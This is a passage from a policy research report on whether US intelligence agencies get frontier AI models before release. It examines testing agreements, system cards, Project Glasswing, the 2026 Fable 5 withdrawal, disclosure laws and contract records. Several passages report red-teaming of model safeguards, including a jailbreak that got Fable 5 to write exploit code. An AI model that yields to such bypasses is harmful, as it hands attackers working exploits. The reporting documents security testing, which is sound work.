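In spring 2026 national security officials tried to take over much of this testing. Mythos Preview's hacking skills had alarmed them, and they argued that intelligence agencies should evaluate models with such skills before release. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in The Washington Post (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*) that the plan had split the administration. One person described a "knife fight" between Commerce officials and national security aides.

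The Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Commerce officials objected that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if spy agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see safety testing as a security operation. Developers that sell to foreign banks and governments do have good reason not to want their customers to think that American spies handle each model first.

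Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking and cyberdefence, but thought Commerce should have a role too, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Himes receives classified briefings, so he may well have known what access the agencies had. His remark does not reveal whether he was asking for early access or defending access they already had.

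The dispute is some evidence against claim 4. If the NSA had already been getting every strong model first through its own channel, national security officials would have had less need to fight Commerce over testing. The evidence is modest, because officials also fight over budgets and over who advises the president, and an agency with excellent private access might still want formal authority over testing.

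By the week of the executive order's planned signing in May, the NSA was expected to have a central role. Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that the agency might handle classified testing of models that the labs offered. The order Trump signed on 2 June gave the NSA that role and left out CAISI.

### The removed announcement and the halt to publication

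CAISI announced its new agreements during this fight, then took the page down within days because of what The Washington Post, as recounted by Lawfare, called "sensitivity" from the White House. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that on 11 May the link led to an error message. Staff were ordered to remove the page but were not told why, The Next Web reported. The text survived because NIST had also emailed the announcement.

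The page contained little sensitive information, and the timing of its removal fits the dispute over who should test. The removal does not show that the agreements had collapsed or that officials were hiding something about them. People familiar with the matter later said that White House officials had given the instruction to remove the page, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story from June carried by Hindustan Times.

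More importantly, the same story reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the June order. CAISI kept evaluating models internally and coordinating with other agencies. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

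Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in a letter asking Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish where possible and work with the NSA (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd saw the NSA's expertise as necessary and did not ask them to remove the agency from testing. He cited two CAISI evaluations as examples of useful published work. Both covered models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download.

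The public lost less evidence about early access from the halt than one might expect, because CAISI already shared most of what it learned about unreleased American models only with the developers. Given the halt, a lack of reports after June 2026 is not evidence that CAISI has stopped testing.

### Where CAISI stands in late 2026

CAISI still exists, under a new name and with less independence. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). As of 8 November, it had no permanent leader and was publishing no research. The White House had forced out one director in April after four days, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked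 to report informally to a White House office.

The centre is also small. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that the centre could use more money and that good testers are hard to recruit because private companies pay far better. A bill to write the centre into law would give it $20 million a year. The shortage of staff gives the centre a practical reason to borrow hacking specialists from the NSA, which makes claim 2 a little more likely.

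The centre tests models but has had little say in what happens to them. Transformer reported that the centre was only peripherally involved when the administration blocked Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and delayed GPT-5.6 in June. Two people familiar with the centre's work told Transformer that its testing and research were continuing as before.

Intelligence officials have also gained influence over AI policy in general. Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, to lead a new body called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). The Associated Press did not report that this body tests models. But the director now has a formal position from which to ask developers for access, which the director did not have when CAISI signed its first agreements.

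### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's institute does the same kind of work with far more money. Transformer put its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The Associated Press put the funding at eight times CAISI's; Transformer's figure for CAISI includes a government loan. The two institutes have worked together since the first agreements. MeriTalk reported in 2024 that the Americans planned to join the British in giving Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on safety.

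The evidence that British government testers see unreleased models is as good as the evidence that American testers do. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Developers normally publish a system card when they launch a model, so the institute must have had these models before launch. CAISI may still have had access, but found less or given the companies its findings on condition that they stayed private.

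The institute's ties to British intelligence are unusually easy to document. In September 2025 it took on an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. These ties do not by themselves prove that GCHQ takes part in tests, since officials change jobs and the cyber centre's main work is defensive. But according to Axios, GCHQ's side has said that it had access to Mythos through the institute.

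British testing could also inform American agencies. CAISI and the British institute have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing, and GCHQ and the NSA have exchanged intelligence for decades. If Larkfield lent L4 to the British institute and nobody else, the NSA could still learn from GCHQ what L4 can do, though this would not give the NSA access to L4 itself.

### Why a test does not show mission use

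Testers need problems with known answers to score a model. Two NSA specialists who spend ten days in March testing L4 would probably run it on mock networks where they had planted weaknesses, and count how many it found. A foreign ministry's real network would make a poor test because nobody could tell what the model had missed. Mission use involves a real target, secret information about it, and access to the model for as long as the operation lasts. A short loan for testing gives an agency little of this.

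The terms in NIST's slides also suggest that the access is for testing. The slides list no permission to use a model in operations, but they are only a summary, and the agreements could contain more. If the tests run on the developer's own machines, its staff could notice an NSA team doing something other than testing.

These barriers are weakest in classified testing. Suppose Larkfield installs a copy of L4, with its safeguards removed, on a classified government network. Larkfield may then be unable to see what anyone asks the model. A hacking team would want that copy, and only the agreement and the agency's own rules would stop the team from using it. NIST has not said that any developer has handed over a copy this way.

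There is a good argument that the distinction between testing and use matters less than it seems, because an intelligence agency benefits from learning what a model can do. For example, the NSA might discover in March that L4 can break a common type of router. It would then know, two months before the public, that other countries' hackers may soon be able to do the same. It could protect American networks, or hurry to use its own method of breaking into foreign ones before the owners repaired them. NIST's slides give some support to this argument, since one of the taskforce's stated goals is to pass findings to the national security community "for use in their mission space".

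The argument is correct that early knowledge is valuable, and this makes claim 2 more important than a claim about testing might seem. It doesn't establish claim 3, which requires an agency to use the model itself. An analyst who reads in March that L4 can break routers has a useful warning but still has to work with older tools.

Testing and mission use overlap when a test uses real software. If the NSA uses L4 to search for unknown flaws in a widely used operating system and finds one, it can report the flaw to the manufacturer or keep it for breaking into computers. If it kept the flaw and used it, the session would have been mission use, even if it was officially labeled a test. CAISI's public statements give no sign that this has happened, but CAISI would be unlikely to mention it publicly if it had.

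## What AI developers disclose

CAISI reveals little about the unreleased models it tests, so developers' publications are the main record of who had a particular model and when. A company usually publishes a launch post and a system card with each major model. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, and it issued several statements in June 2026 when the government made it withdraw two models. These documents help show when private firms got early access, but intelligence agencies hardly appear in them.

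### System cards and the testers they name

A system card can prove claim 1 for a particular model, as the British institute's findings did for GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5. A named tester would notice if the company had invented the tester's findings. Other parts of a card are harder to confirm. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results.

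| Document | Government testers named | Intelligence agencies named |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview system card, April 2026 | None, only "government organizations" | None |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card, June 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | None |
| GPT-5.6 system card, June 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra safety overview, September 2026 | None | None |
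| Gemini 3 Pro safety report, 2025 | None | None |

A model card can leave out the name of an organization that tested the model. In the April card, Anthropic reported results from outside partners it did not identify. One of them had run Mythos Preview on private practice networks with planted weaknesses, including "outdated software, configuration errors, and reused credentials". The UK AI Security Institute used the same phrase for its own practice networks in the June card, in a passage nearly identical to the April one, so it was almost certainly the unnamed tester. Anthropic could have left out the NSA's name in the same way, though nothing in the card suggests that the NSA took part.

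The June card has four sections on the British institute's tests and none on an American agency's. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published three days later, says the company worked with the US government to attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The card also mentions an unnamed partner that tried 30 public jailbreaks on the final safeguards and got no harmful answers. That partner may have been a US agency. CAISI seems likelier than the NSA, because trying public jailbreaks doesn't require the NSA's hacking expertise.

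Developers rarely say when testers first got access to a model. The British institute had early snapshots of Mythos 5 for its hacking tests, but Anthropic doesn't say when it received them. The institute seems to have received the final safeguards only days before launch. Its staff found a first jailbreak within hours, spent about two more days extending it, and were still testing on release day. Calculating a lead time requires the date a tester first had any version of the model, which isn't in the card.

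OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions external jailbreak testing without naming the testers, and refers readers to the full system card. The same month, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra for government review, which the overview does not mention.

Google has been vaguer. Google DeepMind says its safety policy is to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate". A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter complained that Google had not named the outside testers of Gemini 3, and hoped that they included government institutes. Google's launch post for that model mentioned early access for the British institute, so concluding that a tester was absent requires checking all of a company's documents. The Gemini 3 report is older than the other documents in the table, and Google may have changed its practice since.

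British access is not guaranteed either. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1, a later model, out of the institute's pre-release testing and at first let only selected American organisations use it, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. GCHQ therefore could not have learned anything about that model from the institute's tests before release, or passed such findings to the NSA.

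### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's launch post, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says many partners had already been using the model "for several weeks". Private companies therefore had Mythos Preview by some time in March, weeks after Anthropic's staff got it on 24 February.

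On 2 June, Anthropic expanded the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The public got Fable 5 a week later. The original partners had access at least 63 days before the public, and those that started in March had it even earlier.

None of the eleven named partners is a government agency. Anthropic did not name the other 40, and its description of them doesn't suggest that any of them is an intelligence agency. But Defense One later reported that the NSA's red teams had used Mythos under Glasswing, so the public list didn't reliably show who had the model.

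Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic said it had also briefed senior government officials, including at CISA, on Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive abilities before the launch. Officials can learn from a briefing that the model found serious flaws in every major operating system without having access to the model themselves.

An agency that joined Glasswing with the first partners would have had the model months before the public, but at the same time as Apple. That would not support claim 4, which requires the agency to get the model before anyone else outside the developer. For claim 4 to hold for Mythos Preview, the NSA would have needed it before the first partners got it in March, and no developer document contains evidence of that.

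Sharing a model with software companies also makes it less useful for spying. If the NSA uses Mythos Preview to find a flaw in a phone's operating system and keeps it secret, the phone's maker, which is searching with the same model, may find and repair it. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and each repair left intelligence agencies with one fewer to exploit. An agency with exclusive access could have kept its discoveries secret for longer.

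The terms that Anthropic summarised in the April card allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. In practice, Anthropic relied on trust and monitoring to enforce this restriction. It used classifiers to detect misuse but did not block the requests they flagged from these partners. An agency in the programme could have asked for an attack tool and received one. This would have broken the terms unless the agency had negotiated different ones, and Anthropic might have seen the request.

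### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Here too, private companies had used the public model before its release. The launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, quotes customers who had tested Fable 5 on their own work, including one describing what it could do for GitHub's developers.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for records on the government's handling of AI models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check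 users' nationality that quickly, so it cut off access for everyone.

The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested older and weaker models and found that many could identify the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the method more than 99% of the time.

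On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

For five days, selected American organisations had Mythos 5 while the public had neither model. If an intelligence agency was among them, it had a model the public could not get. But Protect Democracy told the court that nobody had published the names of these trusted partners or the criteria for choosing them. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) was still calling for published criteria.

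The withdrawal proves that the government can take a model away from the public, but not that it had the model first. The public had Fable 5 for three days before the order, and Anthropic says it then suspended both models for all users. An agency running its own copy of the weights might have been unaffected, because export controls restrict access by foreigners, not American officials. Anthropic's statements contain no sign that any agency had such a copy.

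Anthropic came closest to naming intelligence agencies in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its account of the settlement. Its list of the offices it had worked with on the approach behind Executive Order 14409 ends with "relevant national security agencies". The NSA is the obvious candidate, given its role under the order. But the phrase refers to policy talks, and Anthropic names only CAISI as having tested the safeguards.

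In the same post, Anthropic promised "designated government partners" expanded early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The partners would also get the safeguards, help from Anthropic's technical staff and computing power for testing. "Expanded" implies that they already had some early access, and Anthropic cites nearly two years of earlier work on pre-release testing. This is good evidence for claim 1 and makes claim 2 a little more likely, since the government may designate the NSA. It doesn't support claim 3, because the stated purpose of the access is to measure the models' abilities and test safeguards.

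### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 24 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group because the federal government had asked for a staggered release, The Information reported. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

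The GPT-5.6 preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI put it more mildly in its launch post, writing that it had "shared" their participation with the government. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* noted that approved organisations could also get versions with relaxed safeguards. The public got GPT-5.6 in July.

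OpenAI also wrote that it had "previewed" its plans and the models' capabilities to the government before the launch. That could mean a slide presentation, a demonstration, or a working account for government testers. In each case, some officials learned what GPT-5.6 could do before the 20 companies could use it, but only a working account would have given them access to the model. OpenAI did not specify which officials saw the preview. The two offices behind the request belong to the White House and are not intelligence agencies.

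Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its limits as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But the government had just taken a competitor's best models offline, and OpenAI was unhappy with the arrangement. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

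OpenAI therefore had reason to publicize the government's influence over its launch, and it did, but it named no agency that had used the model. Perhaps none had, or perhaps OpenAI was willing to complain about a delay but not to reveal a customer.

### Models built for classified customers

Anthropic's Claude Gov is the best-known model made for national security work. The company announced it in June 2025, saying that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using it and that only people working in classified environments could get it. Anthropic advertised intelligence analysis as one of its uses.

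This comes close to proving claim 3 in its literal sense, because intelligence staff were probably using a model that the public could not buy. Anthropic didn't name the agencies, but it would be surprising if none of them did intelligence work. However, most people who ask whether spies get AI first want to know whether spies have abilities that others lack, and Claude Gov's announced advantages, such as fewer refusals, are modest by that measure.

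Claude Gov could have been a newer model than the public had or an adaptation of a public one. Anthropic has not said which public model, if any, it came from, and has published no scores for comparison. Adaptation seems much more likely. Changing when a model refuses and training it further on a few kinds of document costs far less than building a new frontier model, and Anthropic would have had little reason to build one for a handful of agencies. It made Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in a similar way, by putting different safeguards on the same weights.

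Other companies mostly sell governments their ordinary models in more secure environments. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025 so that agencies could run its existing models in their own Microsoft cloud. Google sells Gemini on hardware that can be disconnected from the internet. OpenAI's government programme, announced in June 2025, also offers custom models for national security "on a limited basis". The company has published almost nothing about these models, so they could be stronger than anything on sale, but they could equally be older models trained on a particular agency's forms.

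### Risk reports and share offerings

Anthropic says its risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models together, cover "all of our models at the time of publication". If the company had given the NSA a secret model stronger than Mythos, it would have had to leave that model out of a report it calls comprehensive. This is slight evidence against claim 5, at least for Anthropic, but the company might treat a secret version of L4, for example, as a variant that needs no entry of its own.

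In the June card, Anthropic also considered whether a model that pursued the wrong goals could undermine decisions inside a major government. It judged this unlikely, partly because it believes that governments use its models in more limited ways than Anthropic does, but it admitted to "limited visibility into government use". If an agency runs Claude on a classified network, Anthropic's safety staff may not know what the agency does with it, which could be why they don't discuss mission use.

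Share-offering documents could eventually provide more evidence. Anthropic announced at the start of June that it planned to go public later in the year (9to5Mac, 2026). In a prospectus, a company must describe its business and main risks, and investors can sue over false statements. The company must also disclose any customer that accounts for a tenth or more of its revenue, and US accounting rules count the whole federal government as one customer. Even if the government met that threshold, the figure would not show how much the NSA paid or for which model. US securities rules also forbid companies to put classified information in a prospectus, so even an honest one would omit a secret contract.

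### What the law makes developers disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to requiring disclosure of early access. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it "deploys" a new frontier model, which means making the model available to a third party for use. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count as deployment.

Under this definition, mission use counts as deployment but test access does not. Larkfield can therefore give Commerce Department scientists access to L4 for testing in March without publishing a report. When it lets an NSA team use L4 against a foreign network on 20 April, it has deployed the model and should publish a report by that day, 19 days before L4 goes on sale. An unexplained report about an unreleased model would be a strong clue that the model was already in use.

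The law's exceptions make this clue unlikely to appear. A developer may redact a report to protect national security, although it must describe the redaction as far as security allows. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency, so Larkfield's contract with the NSA could forbid the report. Even a full report doesn't have to list who has the model. A large developer must summarise how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it doesn't have to name them.

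Large developers must also send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A state official might learn of a powerful unreleased model this way months before the public does. These summaries are confidential and concern risk, so they would not normally include an intelligence agency's access.

New York's RAISE Act will add little. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and it mainly covers safety plans and incidents, not government customers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet compelled any disclosure.

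Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of their riskiest models. The reports include any available findings by independent evaluators. The public sees summaries at most. The duty to report applies when a company sells a model in the EU, so a version made only for the NSA would probably never trigger it. The EU's AI Act, which the code supports, also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

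None of the three regimes requires a developer to tell the public which government agencies had a model before release, so a company could give the NSA every model two months early without disclosing it and still comply with all three.

### Silence and denials

Suppose Larkfield publishes a 300-page system card for L4 that never mentions the NSA. The omission would be very weak evidence that the NSA was not involved if, say, 97 of every 100 companies that secretly gave the NSA early access would also leave it out of their cards. All 100 of 100 companies that gave no access would leave it out, so the omission would be almost equally common in both groups.

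The figure of 97 is invented, but companies have strong reasons to keep quiet about work with intelligence agencies. Employees with security clearances can go to prison for revealing classified work, and testing agreements often include confidentiality terms. Working with intelligence agencies may also put off foreign customers, and some of a developer's staff may object to it.

Companies sometimes have reason to advertise government work too. Anthropic announced Claude Gov, and Altman publicly praised the government's review of Astra. A company's silence is therefore somewhat better evidence that an arrangement doesn't exist if the company could legally mention it and might profit from doing so. If Larkfield promotes its work with the Energy Department, the Treasury and the Army but not the CIA, it may have no unclassified contract with the CIA, but the omission is weak evidence about whether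 it has a classified one.

A flat, specific denial would be much stronger. Larkfield might state, "No intelligence agency, or contractor working for one, had access to any version of L4 before 9 May." If that were false, the company could face lawsuits and lose customers' trust over one leaked email. Since Larkfield could safely have said nothing, taking that risk would be a reason to believe the denial.

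How much a denial rules out depends on its wording and on who makes it. "We did not sell L4 to the NSA before release" could be true even if the NSA had tested L4 for free, and a company could say "No agency had L4" if an agency had only an unnamed snapshot or a special version. A press officer without a security clearance could also deny a classified arrangement in good faith. The most convincing denial would come from a senior executive who would have had to approve the access, and it would cover testers, contractors and cloud suppliers.

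Anthropic's statements on Glasswing and the June withdrawal contain no such denial, and neither does OpenAI's overview of Astra. This absence is weak evidence either way, because a company that denied access for L4 and then declined to comment on L5 would in effect have confirmed it for L5. A sensible lawyer would therefore advise against issuing any such denials.

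## Procurement and contract records

Federal agencies have to publish records of most of their purchases, even if developers don't disclose their intelligence customers. If the NSA bought early access to a model through an ordinary contract, a public database would list the seller, date and price. Contract databases are therefore an obvious place to look for evidence of claim 3, but they omit many of the relevant deals, and their entries rarely name a model.

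### How a federal contract becomes public

An agency's contracting officer normally has three business days after a contract is signed to report it to the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS). *Federal Spending Transparency*, from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), calls FPDS the government's main database of purchases, and agencies reported about $755 billion of purchases to it for fiscal 2024. Some of the data also goes to USAspending.gov, the official spending site, usually within five days of signing.

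The General Services Administration closed the public search page for FPDS on 24 February 2026 and moved it to SAM.gov, where users need an account, according to GSA's *FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026* (2026). SAM.gov covers unclassified contracts above a small-purchase limit, which rose from $10,000 to $15,000 for most purchases in October 2025.

Five fields in a contract record are relevant to early access: agency, vendor, dates, description and value. News stories often confuse the ceiling, which is the most an agency may spend under an agreement, with the obligation, which is the money it has committed. The description should say what the agency bought, but USAspending's guide, *About the Data* (2025), warns that some descriptions are administrative codes or "lack meaningful information altogether".

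The Department of Defense withholds its contract reports, including any from the NSA, for 90 days after signing to reduce the risk to military operations (Department of Defense, 2024). If the NSA signed a contract for Larkfield's L4 on 10 March, the report would become public on 8 June, a month after L4 went on sale. However, the department announces awards of $7.5 million or more on its website, usually on the day of the award.

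### What the databases leave out

Federal rules exclude a contract from the database if the entry would contain classified information or compromise national security. An NSA contract for an unreleased hacking model would almost certainly be excluded.

Some intelligence agencies have also withheld unclassified contracts. In December 2007 a Pentagon official granted a waiver that let the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and a smaller counterintelligence office keep their contracts out of the public database. Until then anyone could look up thousands of the two larger agencies' contracts, some worth only tens of dollars, according to FAS's *Intel Agencies to Withhold Contract Info from Public Database*. The waiver covered two fiscal years and needed yearly renewal after that, so it may have lapsed. But failing to find an AI contract in a search is very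 weak evidence that an intelligence agency has none.

The Pentagon has made its best-known AI awards through other transaction agreements, which are binding deals exempt from many of the usual procurement rules. Arkin (2026) told a Senate committee in *Federal Information Transparency* that $77.5 billion of the Pentagon's agreements from fiscal 2021 to 2025 were on SAM.gov but missing from USAspending. The Treasury, which runs USAspending, thinks the law doesn't require the site to include them. GSA recommends USAspending to people who don't want a SAM.gov account, who could easily miss the best-known AI awards as a result.

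A prototype agreement can also lead to a larger production contract. GAO has recommended that the Pentagon systematically track which production contracts followed from prototype agreements. If the Pentagon has trouble linking the two, outside researchers will find it even harder.

Even an agreement that appears in public records can be nearly useless as evidence. In October 2025, US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, awarded OpenAI a one-year agreement worth $3.5 million. HigherGov's *HB00012690001*, a commercial copy of the federal record, describes it only as "AI PLATFORM TRAINING". That could mean teaching staff to use ChatGPT or training a model. The product code, U012, belongs to the federal category for education, which suggests the agreement was for teaching staff.

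The award drew almost no attention for months, although it committed about 75% more money than OpenAI's much-publicised Pentagon agreement of 2025. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* points out that the award was active in March 2026, when OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed that intelligence agencies like the NSA would not use its services. That statement could still be true, because Cyber Command is a military command and not an intelligence agency. But one officer has usually led both Cyber Command and the NSA, so a reader might suspect that the NSA used OpenAI's models through Cyber Command, which nothing in the record supports or excludes.

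Searching the vendor field for "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" could also miss models that agencies get through other companies. Agencies can buy OpenAI's products through a reseller, Carahsoft, or use them through Amazon's or Microsoft's government clouds. Models also come inside other companies' software. In 2025 the Pentagon was already supplying them through Ask Sage, a chat service, and Maven, Palantir's military data system.

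Contractors are supposed to report subcontracts of $30,000 or more, but many don't. GAO estimated that about 70% of one group of small-business research awards involved a subcontractor or consultant, but found subcontract data for only 10% of the awards it reviewed. Entries can also be false. Poulson found two $1 subcontracts to OpenAI that a security researcher had planted to expose a flaw in the system, so a surprising entry needs confirmation from another source.

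Cheap or free access may leave no entry in contract records. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced a deal that let an agency get ChatGPT for $1, far below the reporting limit. A developer that lends a model to government testers for free has no sale to report, and the NSA's use of Mythos through Project Glasswing may not have produced a contract entry either.

### The defence awards of 2025 and 2026

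On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The office wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a task over several steps (CDAO, 2025). Its chief spoke of using "commercially available solutions" in warfighting, intelligence and business systems. That sounds like adapting products already on the market, and the announcement doesn't mention unreleased models.

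On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. The eight were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for data classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists intelligence among the intended uses but gives no prices, model names or delivery dates. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how the department would use the tools.

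Congress had learned little more by July, when Senator Warren (2026) complained in a letter to the defence secretary that the department had disclosed nothing about the contracts except that they permit lawful operational use on classified systems. Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements, which might show whether a company delivers models before release and whether it can switch them off. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects NSPM-11's demands for government control over AI systems to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

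Some classified deals predate the May announcement. Warren's letter cites agreements with xAI and OpenAI, both from February 2026.

Reflection was unusual in having released no model to the public when the Pentagon chose it. The companies agreed only to "provide resources to deploy" their AI, and Reflection could have released a model publicly before putting one on a classified network, so its selection doesn't show that the military had a model nobody else could get. If a defence intelligence agency did use a Reflection model before the public could, claim 3 would be true for that model.

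Anthropic was missing from the May list. The Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk after it refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models, as Defense One reported. Yet NSA red teams had access to Anthropic's Mythos until June. OpenAI was on the list, but its Pentagon contract did not cover the NSA. Inferring the NSA's suppliers from the list would therefore have given the wrong answer for both companies.

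### One award, read closely

OpenAI's agreement HQ0883-25-9-0012 is the easiest award to follow because the Pentagon announced it in detail and a copy of the later database entry is public. The figures below come from the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) and HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, last modified in March 2026.

| Field | Pentagon notice | Database copy |
|---|---|---|
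| Buyer | CDAO | CDAO |
| Total value | $200,000,000 | $1,999,999 |
| Money committed | $1,999,998 | About $2.0 million |
| Expected end | July 2026 | 15 June 2027 |
| Place of work | Mainly the Washington area | Las Vegas |

The two records show that the Pentagon's AI office and OpenAI's government subsidiary had an agreement to develop prototypes from 16 June 2025, and that it was still open in March 2026. The office had committed about $2 million. The $200 million reported in most headlines was apparently a limit on what it might spend later. The place of work is harder to explain, since the description in the database copy also puts most of the work around Washington.

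Both records describe the work as "prototype frontier AI capabilities to address critical national security challenges". CDAO uses "frontier AI" for all the work of companies like OpenAI, including models that anyone can buy, and a prototype might be an ordinary model that OpenAI engineers connect to military data. The description therefore doesn't establish that the Pentagon was getting OpenAI's next model before the public.

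The contract dates don't show when the Pentagon got each model either. The agreement runs for two years, during which OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, among others. The entry would look the same whether the Pentagon got GPT-5.6 a month before the public, a month after, or never. A contract's start date is when the parties agreed to work together, and the company can deliver models at any time after that, or earlier through a free trial.

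OpenAI launched its government programme on the day of the award, and the programme's benefits included insight into what was coming next (OpenAI, 2025). That insight need not include access to an unreleased model. The buyer was the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is not an intelligence agency. Neither record has a field that would show whether the NSA or anyone else later used the prototypes.

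### How long government customers wait

Security authorisations are a better source of dates. Before a federal agency uses a cloud service, it normally checks that the service is approved under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which has several levels. The Defense Department adds its own impact levels. Companies advertise these approvals, often naming the models that government customers can now use.

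GPT-5.6 is the best-documented case. The public got it on 9 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026). Defense One reported that federal customers got it in August, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that they could use it one day after the public (*OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, 2026). That makes the lead time on the quickest ordinary route minus one day.

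OpenAI could move that fast because FedRAMP approves a service, not each model inside it. OpenAI got approval in April at the Moderate level, which covers sensitive but unclassified information (OpenAI, 2026). By July it only had to add the new model to a service agencies were already using.

Other routes took longer:

| Model | Public release | Government route | Available there | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
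| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | OpenAI's own FedRAMP service | 10 July 2026 | −1 day |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | 9 July 2026 | Amazon's government cloud | August 2026 | −23 to −53 days |
| GPT-5.6, all versions | 9 July 2026 | Microsoft's government cloud | 9 September 2026 | −62 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By 9 June 2026 | Amazon's government cloud | 16–30 June 2026 | −7 days or longer |
| o3 | April 2025 | Classified network at Los Alamos | By August 2025 | Up to about −4 months |
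| Newest ChatGPT models | Before or during May 2026 | CIA and NSA classified networks | Not yet, as of May 2026 | Negative, length unknown |

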